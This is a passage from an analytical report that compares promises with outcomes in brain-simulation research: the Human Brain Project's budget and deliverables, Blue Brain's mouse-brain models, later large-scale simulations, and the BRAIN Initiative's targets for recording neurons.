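| Set concrete long-term objectives that are achievable in the time available | Reviewers were still asking for "clear and verifiable targets" in June 2018 |
| Concentrate on fewer activities | Leaders narrowed the science to three areas for 2020 to 2023 |
| Develop complementary models at several scales, and computing platforms to run them | Researchers linked whole-brain models to networks of simplified neurons |
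| Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience (the study of brain circuits) into the project | An open call brought in new groups, who worked on four main topics |
| Spend part of the budget on open calls | The project invited new partners several times, with nine calls in 2018 to 2020 |
| Communicate a sharper mission clearly and faithfully | Leaders rewrote the vision and mission in October 2018 |

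Pipa and colleagues concluded that the consortium "responded in full", but the June 2018 review makes that hard to accept for the first recommendation. The reviewers praised the science and the collaboration, but they also wanted a roadmap with a timeline and verifiable targets. The mediators had asked for much the same thing more than three years earlier, and the project was now nearly halfway through. Mortensen listed an updated roadmap among the project's responses.

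According to Destexhe, the new governing panel initially had 12 members. The board elected Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Research Centre Jülich in Germany, to chair the scientific leadership, and she was scientific director from 2016 until the project ended. The Human Brain Project and Blue Brain separated in practice, as the EU had also asked. Markram kept Blue Brain and its goal of simulating a brain cell by cell. According to Frégnac, he didn't attend the Human Brain Project's closing ceremonies in 2023.

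### The phases and the budget

The EU funded the project in stages. Mortensen's slides list the dates and amounts, although funding for the last phase was only planned when he presented them.

| Phase | Dates | EU money (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up phase | October 2013 to March 2016 | 54 |
| First specific grant agreement | April 2016 to March 2018 | 89 |
| Second specific grant agreement | April 2018 to March 2020 | 88 |
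| Supercomputing and data services | January 2018 to December 2023 | 25 |
| Third specific grant agreement | April 2020 to March 2023 | 150 (planned) |
| Total | | 406 |

Sources disagree about how much the EU spent. Pipa and colleagues describe €607 million as EU funding, but according to Scientific American that was the total, of which the EU paid €406 million. Mortensen's amounts for the individual phases also add up to exactly €406 million. The EU's share was therefore about two thirds, and the figure in the official assessment is almost certainly the total from all sources.

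The corrected figure can be compared with EPFL's 2013 estimate of €1.19 billion because both cover the whole project, which received about half of the estimated amount. The EU paid nearly as much as Frégnac and Laurent had expected. Other funders paid about €200 million, although the plan had relied on them for more than half of the total. Most of the shortfall was therefore in the money that partners had to raise, the part of the plan that the signatories of the open letter had refused to support. The figures do not show whether the boycott caused the shortfall.

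The project kept at least one dated promise. In 2013 its website said that research platforms would open within thirty months. Six opened in 2016, the year the thirty-month ramp-up phase ended, which gives a schedule ratio close to 1.

Attracting users took longer. In November 2018 the brain simulation platform had 502 active users, and the neurorobotics platform, which connects simulated brains to robots, had 503 registered users. Nine hospitals had installed the medical platform, which lets researchers analyse patient data without it leaving the hospital, but only three had contributed data. By March 2020 the medical platform was running in 30 hospitals with 20,000 datasets, according to CORDIS. Pipa and colleagues still described its use as limited.

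Amunts told *Nature* that the platforms were also "rather independent" of each other at first. To connect them, the project launched EBRAINS in 2019. Researchers can use its website and services to find brain data, atlases, models and computing time. In 2021 EBRAINS joined the European Strategy Forum's roadmap of research infrastructures, a list of facilities that European governments consider important. In its last phase, the project concentrated on EBRAINS and six "showcases", demonstrations that combined several groups' tools.

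The project stopped funding research at the end of September 2023, ten years after it began. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS going, then reopened the call in June after negotiating with the project. Frégnac criticised the team's unsuccessful request for several dozen administrative posts. He thought the project had already made that mistake in 2013, when it filled 52 such posts before consolidating its science.

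In January 2024 the Commission granted €38 million for EBRAINS 2.0, a project to develop the services further until 2026. That is about €13 million a year, compared with an average of about €41 million a year in EU funding for the Human Brain Project. Pipa and colleagues expected EBRAINS to rely more on private investment after its free early-adoption period and warned that expanding it would require further public support. They also thought EBRAINS still had to demonstrate its value to companies and become easier to use.

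### What the project delivered

The Multilevel Human Brain Atlas is the clearest success, because anyone can open it and check what it contains. Researchers cut post-mortem brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and scanned the sections. They assembled the images in three dimensions and marked boundaries between areas where the arrangement of cells changed. People's brains differ, so the maps combine several brains and give the probability of finding an area at a given position.

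The atlas has more than 200 of these maps, and it helped researchers identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. It also includes BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution. The atlas's whole-brain connection data come from diffusion MRI scans of 78 people, so they show fibre bundles, not single synapses.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient is the project's best-known medical result. Some people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs, and surgeons may offer to remove the tissue where their seizures start, if they can find it. The researchers build a model of the patient's brain in four steps:

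1. They use MRI scans to divide the patient's brain into regions and estimate how strongly fibre bundles connect them.
2. They give each region a set of equations that can produce seizure-like activity.
3. They adjust the model until it reproduces seizures recorded through electrodes in the patient's brain, using Bayesian inference, a statistical method that estimates which settings best explain the data.
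4. They read off which regions are most prone to start seizures and give the surgeons that information.

The result simulates one particular person's brain, but not its individual cells.

A clinical trial called EPINOV began in June 2019 to test whether the model improves the results of surgery. It recruited 356 patients in France, at 11 hospitals according to *Nature* and 13 according to Pipa and colleagues. When the panel finished its assessment in July 2024, it expected the results within months, yet it wrote in one sentence that the trial had validated the method. That claim was premature without results, and the evidence at that point showed only that a promising tool had reached a large clinical trial.

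The Human Brain Project's share of the credit for the epilepsy work is also uncertain. According to Frégnac, The Virtual Brain, the software behind the patient models, dates from 2008, five years before the project started. Viktor Jirsa, the neuroscientist who leads the work, says he could not have done the trial outside EBRAINS. Both statements can be true if the project turned an existing method into one that hospitals could use.

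The Human Brain Project's neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, both existed before 2013. SpiNNaker, built in Manchester, uses many simple digital processors that send each other short messages resembling spikes. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons and run much faster than real ones. The project paid for the software that opened both machines to outside users and for second versions of the hardware.

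During the project, SpiNNaker grew to a million processors. Mortensen said it could simulate a billion point neurons, which he equated to about 1 per cent of the human brain or ten mouse brains. According to Pipa and colleagues, the project's two neuromorphic machines were the only large ones in the world open to the public. This was a technical lead, although the neurons they simulate are far simpler than Blue Brain's detailed neurons.

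Another result helped people with spinal cord injuries. Researchers used computer models, partly developed in the project, to decide where to place electrodes on a patient's spine and when to send pulses through them. After months of training, patients could walk with stimulation and some support for their body weight.

At the end of the project, EBRAINS offered more than 1,000 datasets, 250 models and about 160 tools designed to work together. It had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions in September 2023, and the number later passed 10,000. Pipa and colleagues call the 8,475 "returning users" in their summary, but later warn that the project's user figures may be biased because they do not separate out people who logged in only once. Pipa and colleagues also could not tell how many users came from outside the project. The atlas had about 1,500 different users a month in 2024, which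 may be a better guide to regular use of that service.

The researchers also published over 3,000 papers and reports, filed 92 patent applications and founded 12 companies. By the time of the assessment, patent offices had granted 12 of the patents.

### The panel's praise and Frégnac's criticism

Pipa and colleagues published their assessment on 19 September 2024, eight months later than expected. They credited the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and a "transformative impact" on several fields. Frégnac had told *Nature* a year earlier, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." He accepted that the atlases were state of the art and the simulations impressive, but objected that the central ideas of neuroscience had hardly changed and that nobody had combined the brain's scales, from molecules and cells to whole regions, into one model.

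The individual chapters of the panel's report support him more than its summary does. The panel found that early work in cognitive science had produced "no major breakthroughs" and that even in the last years some studies had no clear connection to the rest of the project. It called the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented" and noted that few of the resulting products had reached EBRAINS. It also found that the robotics groups had only partly connected their work to the brain models, and that the virtual brain models could not yet represent processes such as cognition. Jirsa, who sat on the project's board, told *Nature* that neurorobotics still had "zero link" to the clinical groups.

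The panel and Frégnac agree about many of the facts but disagree about how much weight to give the infrastructure. The panel considered EBRAINS a lasting achievement that smaller projects could not have produced, and John Ngai, the director of the US BRAIN Initiative, also called it a valuable tool. Frégnac expected a flagship to change how scientists understand the brain. Fred Wolf, a theorist in Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, told *Nature* that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough.

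Frégnac also made a more technical criticism of using models to supply missing data. The project's leaders wanted to predict measurements that nobody could make and add the predictions to the databases, where later models could use them to generate further predictions. Frégnac argued that the resulting data would describe the models and could no longer be attributed to a real brain. He wrote that physicists can often rely on calculated values because their theories are strong enough, but neuroscience has no such theory. His argument does not apply in the same way to the epilepsy models, because recordings from the patient constrain each one and surgeons can check it against the outcome of the operation.

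He also criticised the averaging behind whole-brain models, which treat differences between individual neurons as random variation around a mean. He thought those differences carry information that averaging destroys, and that the project had reduced its original ambition by moving from cell-level models to averaged ones. Destexhe gives a practical reason for averaging. Brain scans and scalp recordings measure the combined activity of many cells, so modelling single cells offers little advantage to a researcher who only wants to explain those signals.

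The assessment is weaker as evidence because its five panel experts, though from outside the project, had all taken part in its periodic reviews, so they were partly judging a course that reviewers like them had approved. Much of their evidence also came from the project's own reports and from interviews with its scientists. Frégnac had worked in the early project and then became one of its best-known critics. He says he never used its platforms and was not evaluating individual results, so his judgement is more useful on strategy than on the quality of EBRAINS.

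By his account, the graphene flagship delivered 60 to 70 per cent of the specific applications it had promised, and economists estimated its effect on jobs and output. He found no study that measured the Human Brain Project against its promises as thoroughly, and he blamed this partly on objectives that kept changing and reviewers who changed between phases.

### How the goal changed, and which one the panel scored

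The table below shows how the objectives changed across successive texts. The last two, both from 2024, are the panel's assessment and *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a position paper by over 100 researchers (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024).

| Date | Text | Stated goal | Place of whole-brain simulation or emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Flagship proposal | "To pave the way to simulating the complete human brain" | Main goal |
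| 2012 | Grant proposal | An integrated computing infrastructure for brain research | "Ultimately", to emulate the brain's computational capabilities |
| 2015 | Framework agreement | Platforms providing "high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains" | Reconstruction as a deliverable, emulation as the ultimate aim |
| October 2018 | Revised vision and mission | A European infrastructure that deepens understanding of the brain | None |
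| 2020 | CORDIS report on 2018 to 2020 | Computing tools to analyse brain data and understand the brain | One of several aims |
| 2024 | Amunts and colleagues | "A deeper understanding of the brain" | None in their summary of the 2013 aim |
| 2024 | Pipa and colleagues | A federated computing infrastructure | Quoted as history |

The change was gradual and sometimes reversed. Emulation disappeared from the October 2018 vision but returned in the official report on the same period. By the end, the consortium had rejected the original idea outright. In a paper that Frégnac quotes, its members wrote that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable" nor of clear practical use.

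In 2015 the project's leaders openly revised its goals. The mediators had told them to choose objectives they could reach in time and to explain them accurately. Revising the goals was better than continuing to promise a whole-brain simulation after experts had called it overly ambitious.

Goal drift occurred at the final assessment, when the panel chose what to measure. Pipa and colleagues judged the project against its "specific objectives", by which they meant the infrastructure. They quoted the emulation goal in their account of the project's history, but they did not assess how close the project had come to emulating the brain or explain why they left that goal out. Their executive summary, the part most officials are likely to read, does not mention it.

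The Human Brain Project set 15 indicators to monitor its performance and the use of EBRAINS. It exceeded its targets on nine and at best matched them on the other six. Among the nine, the panel highlighted those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it. Exceeding these targets is good evidence that people adopted the infrastructure, but a count of institutions doesn't measure progress toward simulating a brain.

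### Whether infrastructure was always the aim

The project's defenders say that critics have judged it by a goal it never had. Destexhe argues that journalists confused it with Blue Brain. He wrote that simulating the human brain in detail was only a small part of the plan, "perhaps 10%" of the budget and effort. Technology such as databases, atlases and neuromorphic computers took the largest share. He describes the original goal as using information technology to understand the brain and its diseases better. Amunts similarly said in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, a press release about the assessment, that the vision had been "a change in the way neuroscience is done" and that the project had achieved it.

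The 2012 texts mostly support them, since both the report to the Commission and the grant proposal put infrastructure first. The Human Brain Project built the platforms that were the main item in its contract with the EU, and they became EBRAINS.

The main goal of the 2010 proposal was to prepare for simulating the complete human brain, so the defence is accurate for the contract but not for the competition that led to it. Frégnac's account of the 2012 negotiations explains how the contract came to differ from the proposal.

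Destexhe's own commentary also weakens the strongest form of the defence. He acknowledges that the ten-year plan proposed a detailed simulation of the human brain and later says that the project abandoned simulation at cellular resolution, so this must have been one of its goals. His 10 per cent is a personal estimate, and a goal can be important even if it receives a small share of the budget. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubted that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

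Frégnac goes further, writing that most participants were convinced from the start that nobody would simulate a fully digitised human brain within ten years, the goal that made the project famous. He adds that most of them probably did not regard delivering it as mandatory. He offers no survey to support this, and he wrote it after the project had ended, when it was easy to remember having been doubtful.

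The infrastructure counts as delivered, since the platforms opened in 2016 and EBRAINS in 2019, both within the project's ten years. The detailed simulation of a human brain counts as replaced, because the project's leaders abandoned it in favour of whole-brain models and shared tools. Emulating the brain's computational capabilities is harder to classify. The grant proposal gave no date for it beyond "ultimately", so it cannot be called late, and the panel did not judge it in the final assessment.

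## How far detailed brain simulation had come by 2026

After the Human Brain Project dropped cell-level simulation, Markram's team at Blue Brain continued it with a mouse brain instead of a human one. The chart in his 2012 article had projected a complete rodent brain in 2014. That year, according to the Blue Brain Project timeline, the team finished a validated reconstruction of one small circuit from the cortex of young rats.

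### Blue Brain's models, 2015 to 2024

The team published the circuit in the journal *Cell* in October 2015, and 82 scientists contributed to the paper. It again generated the wiring from rules. In a piece of brain the size of a pinhead, these rules reduced about a billion points where branches touch to about 40 million possible synapses, according to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*. In 2005 this calculation took the project's first supercomputer two weeks, but later machines did it in seconds.

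A companion paper predicted the positions of nearly 40 million synapses in a block of tissue about 100,000 times larger than any previously analysed with electron microscopy. Nobody could check each predicted synapse, so the team checked the circuit's activity instead. It reported that the simulation replicated a range of earlier experiments on living animals, a harder test than the 2008 comparison with slices. The team also concluded that its digital copy "behaves like a real part of the brain", a broader claim than those experiments could support.

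Over the next nine years the team produced both maps and running models.

| Year | Result | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cell atlas of the whole mouse brain | Number, type and position of cells in 737 regions |
| 2019 | Wiring rules for the mouse neocortex | 10 million neurons, 88 billion synapses |
| 2023 | Model of a circuit in the mouse thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain | 14,000 neurons, 6 million synapses |
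| 2023 | Model of the rat somatosensory cortex, which processes touch | Over 4 million neurons, more than 14 billion connections |
| 2024 | Model of CA1, part of the rat hippocampus | The whole region at full scale |

The first two results cover the most tissue, but neither simulates any activity. The 2019 paper gives rules that generate possible connections, and its title calls the result a "null model", a baseline for comparison with real wiring. The thalamus model is far smaller, but it simulates activity and reproduced several independent experimental findings from both waking and sleep. In 2024 the team released its hippocampus and somatosensory cortex models to the public with four papers, according to the Blue Brain Project's *News and Press Releases*, and six more papers reported what researchers had learned from the models.

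Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. By then the team had published around 300 papers and written over 18 million lines of code. In 2025 an independent non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, took over the software and began to offer it through online laboratories, where researchers can build and run brain models.

### Whether Blue Brain finished a mouse brain

In the FAQ, which dates from 2022 or later, the team expected to have a first draft of an entire mouse brain "by around 2024", with around 100 million neurons of about 1,000 types and around a trillion synapses. The Swiss government was paying about $22 million a year for this work. In 2020 Markram had been more cautious, telling Mackenzie that the first draft would come "by 2024-2028".

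By its final year, the Blue Brain Project had changed its definition of success. According to its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the mission meant overcoming most of the obstacles to "semi-automated algorithmic reconstruction" of mouse brains. The resulting models represent an average mouse rather than a particular one, and they are detailed for most parts of the brain but simplified for the parts scientists know least about. The team still promised a reference model of the whole brain, but it could now declare the mission accomplished because of the methods it had developed.

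In its closing statement, the Blue Brain Project listed the main algorithms it had developed, including those for simulating "the whole mouse brain on supercomputers and in the cloud". This is a claim about what the software can do, and it does not establish that anyone simulated a complete mouse brain, for how long, or with what results.

The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses as "modeled". The two figures probably describe different models. Seventy million is the number of neurons in a whole mouse brain, but 88 billion is the number of synapses in the 2019 model of the neocortex alone, and less than a tenth of the trillion that the team expected in the whole brain.

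The list of papers in the Blue Brain Project's *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* is better evidence, because the team compiled it to show what it had achieved. Its section on validating digital brain tissue lists three papers, all about regions of the rat brain. No title on the list mentions a simulation of the whole mouse brain. The closest is a 2024 preprint on generating brain-wide wiring from artificial nerve fibres.

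In October 2024 the Blue Brain team previewed its public platform at a large neuroscience conference. The platform offered an atlas of the mouse brain and detailed "models of brain regions", according to EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024). The team may have run a whole-brain model internally, but outsiders can't judge how well such a model worked without a published comparison with a living mouse.

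### Simulations by other groups

In November 2025 researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle, presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and it ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as a copy of the cortex at rest. The program models each neuron as a tree of hundreds of small compartments and calculates the voltage in each one. GeekWire (2025) reported that one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute.

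This is a much larger running model of detailed neurons than the 100 columns Blue Brain had reached by 2012, but its neurons are somewhat simpler. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulation's developers, identifies them as "perisomatic" models, which have active ion channels only around the cell body. The model also has less than a third of the 88 billion synapses that Blue Brain predicted for the same tissue.

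Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, described it as a test of technical feasibility. He warned that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or inaccurate. The model's connections cannot change with experience, its sensory input is crude, and it lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole populations of neurons respond.

Other groups have reached the size of a human brain by using point neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. They built the model in four steps:

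1. They divided the brain into small blocks and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter on an MRI scan.
2. They used diffusion MRI to estimate how strongly each block connects to the others.
3. They drew the individual synapses at random to fit those estimates.
4. They added random background input and let the neurons fire.

The MRI data constrain the connections between blocks, but the connections between individual neurons are random. This let the researchers save memory by not storing most of the synapses. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates its synapses from the same random seed, so they are the same each time. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the original. The method would not work for a measured wiring diagram, which no formula could regenerate, or for synapses that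 change as the brain learns.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed | 32 times slower than real time |
| Digital Brain, an earlier human-scale model | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
| CerebroSim on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 24 petaflops sustained |
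| Patch of cortex on specialised chips (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | 22.7 times faster than real time |

The speeds for the Digital Brain come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. The last row comes from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). Speed matters because animals learn over hours or days. At 32 times slower than real time, Fugaku would take 32 days to simulate one day of a mouse's life.

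Simulations with measured wiring are much smaller. One group built a point neuron model of the whole fruit fly brain, with roughly 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, using a connectome from electron microscopy. It has about a millionth as many neurons as CerebroSim, but its creators did not have to guess which cells connect.

### Faster computers and missing measurements

Markram's 2012 forecast depended on exaflop computers and enough biological data to build the models. Frontier, the first US exaflop machine, reached that speed in 2022, only two to four years later than he had estimated.

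In its FAQ, the project puts much of the blame on hardware, admitting that the team relied on the computer industry's targets and expected powerful enough machines sooner. In 2020 Markram said that simulating a human brain would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than Blue Brain's. That machine ran at 0.8 petaflops in its first phase, so his estimate was roughly an exaflop, as it had been in 2012.

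That estimate now looks too low. Feng and colleagues put the performance of the Fugaku run at about 7.3 petaflops. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating 86 billion neurons of the same kind in real time would take around 2,200 exaflops. A computer that sustained one exaflop would need about 37 minutes to simulate one second. This calculation is rough, and a slow simulation can still be useful, but it suggests that a detailed human brain would not be easy to simulate even on exascale machines.

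A computer's peak speed is also a poor guide to how fast it will run a brain simulation. The Fugaku run used less than 2 per cent of the machine's peak speed, and CerebroSim used about 1 per cent of its processors' peak. Neurons fire rarely and send brief signals to thousands of others, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for memory or for messages. The average message in CerebroSim was 357 bytes, but computer networks work best with messages of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

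The second problem is measurement, which faster hardware would not solve. A detailed model needs the number and location of each cell's ion channels and the strength of its synapses. Electron microscopy reveals the connections but very little about the molecules that determine their strength. Recordings of activity could supply some of the missing information, but by late 2025 nobody had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues describe data on structure and function from the same individual as "exceptionally rare" and today's models as "severely data-constrained".

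The modellers also cite a lack of data. Feng and colleagues left out learning because there was too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Arkhipov said that adding learning, neuromodulators and better sensory input to the mouse cortex simulation would take "much more data than currently available".

Markram also attributed the missed deadline partly to slow data sharing. He told Mackenzie that he had expected neuroscientists to share "massive amounts" of experimental results in common databases and to agree on standards for labelling them, but that progress had been slower than he hoped. He said his public promises were "vision statements", which the media had turned into something different from the milestones in the grants.

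Poor data sharing probably slowed the project down, but it cannot be the main explanation, because many of the necessary measurements did not exist. According to the FAQ itself, mapping every detail of a brain by experiment is not feasible, and most components of the models "are inferred, not experimentally measured". Blue Brain's method was meant to overcome this shortage of measurements, so the shortage is a weak excuse for its failure to deliver on time.

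### Why a running model proves little

Researchers usually can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its parameters are right, so missing measurements matter more. The reason is degeneracy, meaning that different settings can produce the same output, which can happen even in a model of a single point neuron.

In the simplest common model, an input current *I* flows into a cell with electrical resistance *R*, and the voltage climbs towards the product *RI*. If it reaches a threshold *θ*, the cell fires and starts again. Leaving out the short pause after each spike, the time between spikes is

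*T* = *τ* ln(*RI* / (*RI* − *θ*)),

where *τ* measures how quickly the cell's voltage responds. The current and the resistance affect the result only through their product. Take a threshold of 15 millivolts and a *τ* of 20 milliseconds. Cell A has a resistance of 100 megaohms and receives 0.2 nanoamperes, while cell B has 200 megaohms and receives 0.1. In both, *RI* is 20 millivolts, so both fire about 36 times a second. A researcher who only recorded the spikes could not tell which cell was which.

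The difference appears when both cells receive an extra 0.05 nanoamperes. *RI* rises to 25 millivolts in cell A and 30 in cell B, and cell A now fires about 55 times a second and cell B about 72. A modeller who had chosen A's settings for a cell that was really like B would have matched the original recording perfectly but wrongly predicted the effect of the extra current.

Detailed brain models have vast numbers of parameters. Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, describes them as "non-identifiable", meaning that the data do not single out one correct set of parameters. He adds that the same damage can be disastrous in one brain and harmless in another. A model that reproduces healthy activity may therefore still be wrong about disease, which is one of the main things its builders want to study.

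Lifelike patterns of activity are weak evidence for a similar reason. Supporters of Blue Brain pointed to waves that travelled through the simulated tissue although nobody had programmed them in. Jirsa calls such waves "far from surprising" because most theorists can predict their speed and shape with pencil and paper from the network's architecture. Many networks of that general design produce waves, even when the details are wrong.

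Feng and colleagues compared epileptic with normal brain activity by plotting the spikes of 5,638 simulated neurons. They described the epileptic version as more clustered and less stable, which is "consistent with" disease, but many other networks with disturbed excitation would look like that too. A stricter test would be whether the model could predict the recorded activity of neurons that had not been used to build it, or the effect of switching particular cells off.

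Jirsa does not think this defeats detailed modelling. He argues that modellers should look for the whole range of settings that work and treat that range as part of the result, since it may explain how brains withstand injury. He led part of the Human Brain Project and admires Markram, so he is not neutral, but his proposal is reasonable. It would also take a lot of computing time. Trying just two values for each of ten parameters in a simulation of the mouse cortex, with ten seconds of activity per run, would take 1,024 runs and occupy Fugaku for nearly four days. With 20 parameters, it would take more than ten years. Better search methods would need fewer runs, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of simplified brain models, also judges large spiking models poorly suited to repeated searches of this kind.

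Another test would be to compare a simulated animal's behaviour with a real one's. Jirsa doubts that this can settle much yet, because scientists lack a precise description of behaviour, except perhaps for simple invertebrates with fixed reflexes. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic and want standard tests that combine predicted activity, behaviour in a simulated body and responses to deliberate interference. They suggest starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, where researchers can collect all the necessary data from the same animals.

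### The verdict on the 2012 chart

| Date in the chart | Stage | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Single neuron | Model ready by the end of 2005 | Delivered |
| 2008 | Cortical column | Running by March 2008, with a full paper on a validated circuit in 2015 | Delivered |
| 2011 | 100 columns | Simulated by February 2012 | Delivered |
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain | Whole-mouse atlas, wiring methods and models of some regions by 2024 | Loose reading: delivered late. Strict reading: not delivered |
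| 2023 | Complete human brain | Both projects gave up the goal | Replaced |

Only the last two rows were forecasts.

Whether the promised rodent brain was delivered depends on what "complete" means. On a loose reading, a team needs only a method that can place every neuron in a mouse brain and generate its connections, with simplified models where knowledge is poor. Blue Brain claimed this in 2024, ten years late. The schedule ratio is about 5, counting from the June 2012 article and taking the end of 2014 as the deadline.

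On a strict reading, a complete rodent brain means a running simulation that has detailed neurons throughout, like the columns in the chart's earlier rows, and has been compared with a living animal. Nobody had published one by December 2026, which makes the ratio at least 5.8. The strict reading is fairer because the chart presented the rodent brain as 100 copies of a circuit the team had already simulated in detail. The ratios on both readings are high partly because the article appeared close to its deadline. Counted from Blue Brain's start in 2005, the ratio is about 2 on either reading.

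At the Bern meeting, Martin made a much more accurate forecast, that researchers would reach this level of detail in at most a few regions by 2022. Even at the end of 2024, the project's validated models covered only parts of the rat's cortex and hippocampus and a small piece of the mouse thalamus.

Size alone would be a meaningless test of Markram's plan to simulate the human brain, because IBM's 2012 simulation of simple neurons already passed that test. Later human-scale simulations use better estimates of the connections between regions, but they still model neurons as points rather than as the detailed cells in Markram's plan.

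The ten years promised in the 2009 lecture also passed without a simulated brain. Blue Brain's FAQ says that simulating the human brain "is not the goal" and that no such project has begun. It adds that one would need massive funding and an international collaboration, but could then produce a rough first draft "within about 10 years".

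## The US BRAIN Initiative, 2013 to 2026

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project both tried to model brains with too few measurements. In the United States, Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues proposed building better measuring instruments first. In *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012), they called for a large, public, international project. They argued that a neural circuit's function arises from the coordinated activity of many neurons, so researchers who record a few cells at a time will miss it.

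President Barack Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013. *Report on NSF Kavli BRAIN Mtg 1* (2013), from a meeting of scientists that year to discuss the initiative, traces it to the Brain Activity Map, a proposal to map the activity of all the brain's neurons. The report quotes a more modest aim for the initiative itself, to give scientists "the tools they need to get a dynamic picture of the brain".

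### The neuron targets of 2013

In March 2013, less than a month before the launch, the Brain Activity Map group wrote in *Science* that it should be possible to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years (Alivisatos et al., 2013). The group expected that number to grow at least tenfold by year ten. By year fifteen, it expected researchers to be able to observe a million neurons "with markedly reduced invasiveness", enough to study the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex.

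These targets are easier to check than Markram's, because anyone can count the neurons in a recording. But they were loosely worded, so a team could meet the five-year target by either monitoring or controlling neurons, in any animal. The group also left speed out of the targets, although elsewhere in the article it called for tools with "cellular and millisecond resolution".

The project's leaders expected work on human brains to take longer, allowing about 20 years to develop the technology for collecting and interpreting human data, according to BioCentury's *Big brain science*. Like Markram, Alivisatos compared his project with the Human Genome Project, and he expected a similar economic return. BioCentury objected that it was unclear what a brain activity map would produce or whether it would lead to treatments faster than more focused research.

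### From 100,000 neurons to a million

Most very large recordings use calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and researchers engineer the cells to make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises. A microscope films the glow.

NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014) describes the state of the art fifteen months after the targets appeared. Researchers typically recorded tens to hundreds of neurons at once, using electrodes or fast calcium imaging. At much lower speeds, they had recorded up to 100,000 neurons in young zebrafish, which are transparent. On a loose reading of the 2018 target, they had already passed it by June 2014.

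A mouse's brain scatters light, which makes it much harder to film. In August 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York published light beads microscopy, a technique that splits a laser beam into 30 beams that focus at different depths. The pulses arrive one after another, so the timing of each flash of fluorescence shows which depth it came from. Earlier microscopes that split and delayed a beam had recorded 12,000 neurons, according to The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain*. Vaziri's team recorded more than a million in about 16 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, and he said nobody had recorded so many at once.

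Rockefeller University's *New microscopy technique reveals activity of one million neurons* describes the recordings as "near-simultaneous", which is more accurate. The microscope scanned the million-neuron volume only about twice a second, and a smaller volume with over 200,000 neurons about five times a second. A spike can last less than a millisecond, so a neuron could fire many times between scans. Millisecond resolution would take about 1,000 scans a second, 500 times the rate for the million-neuron volume. A faster microscope would not be enough, because the calcium signal outlasts the spike that caused it, so the 2014 plan also called for proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage.

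The technique also fell short on depth and invasiveness. The imaged volume was only half a millimetre deep and held about one in 70 of a mouse's neurons. To see that much cortex, researchers normally replace a piece of the animal's skull with a glass window. This is hard to call markedly less invasive, and NIH listed gentler optical access among its goals for 2021 to 2025.

| Target date | Target | What researchers had recorded | Verdict |
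|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Up to 100,000 in young zebrafish by June 2014, at low speed | Delivered |
| March 2023 | At least ten times as many | Over 200,000 in mouse cortex in 2021, about five scans a second | Delivered |
| March 2028 | 1 million, with markedly less invasive methods | About 1 million in mouse cortex in 2021, about two scans a second | Number delivered early, invasiveness not yet due |

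Vaziri's team recorded a million neurons in a little over eight of the fifteen years, a schedule ratio of about 0.56 if only the number of neurons counts. None of these recordings meets the stricter standard of single spikes at millisecond resolution.

The targets described what researchers in general would be able to do, so whether they were met does not depend on who funded the microscopes. The source of funding is relevant to how much credit the initiative deserves. Microscopes were already improving before 2013, so meeting the targets does not by itself show that the initiative caused the progress.

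### How the 2014 plan changed the promise

Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford led the group of 15 scientists who wrote *BRAIN 2025* for NIH. Three members had signed the 2013 article, including Terry Sejnowski, the early sceptic of Blue Brain.

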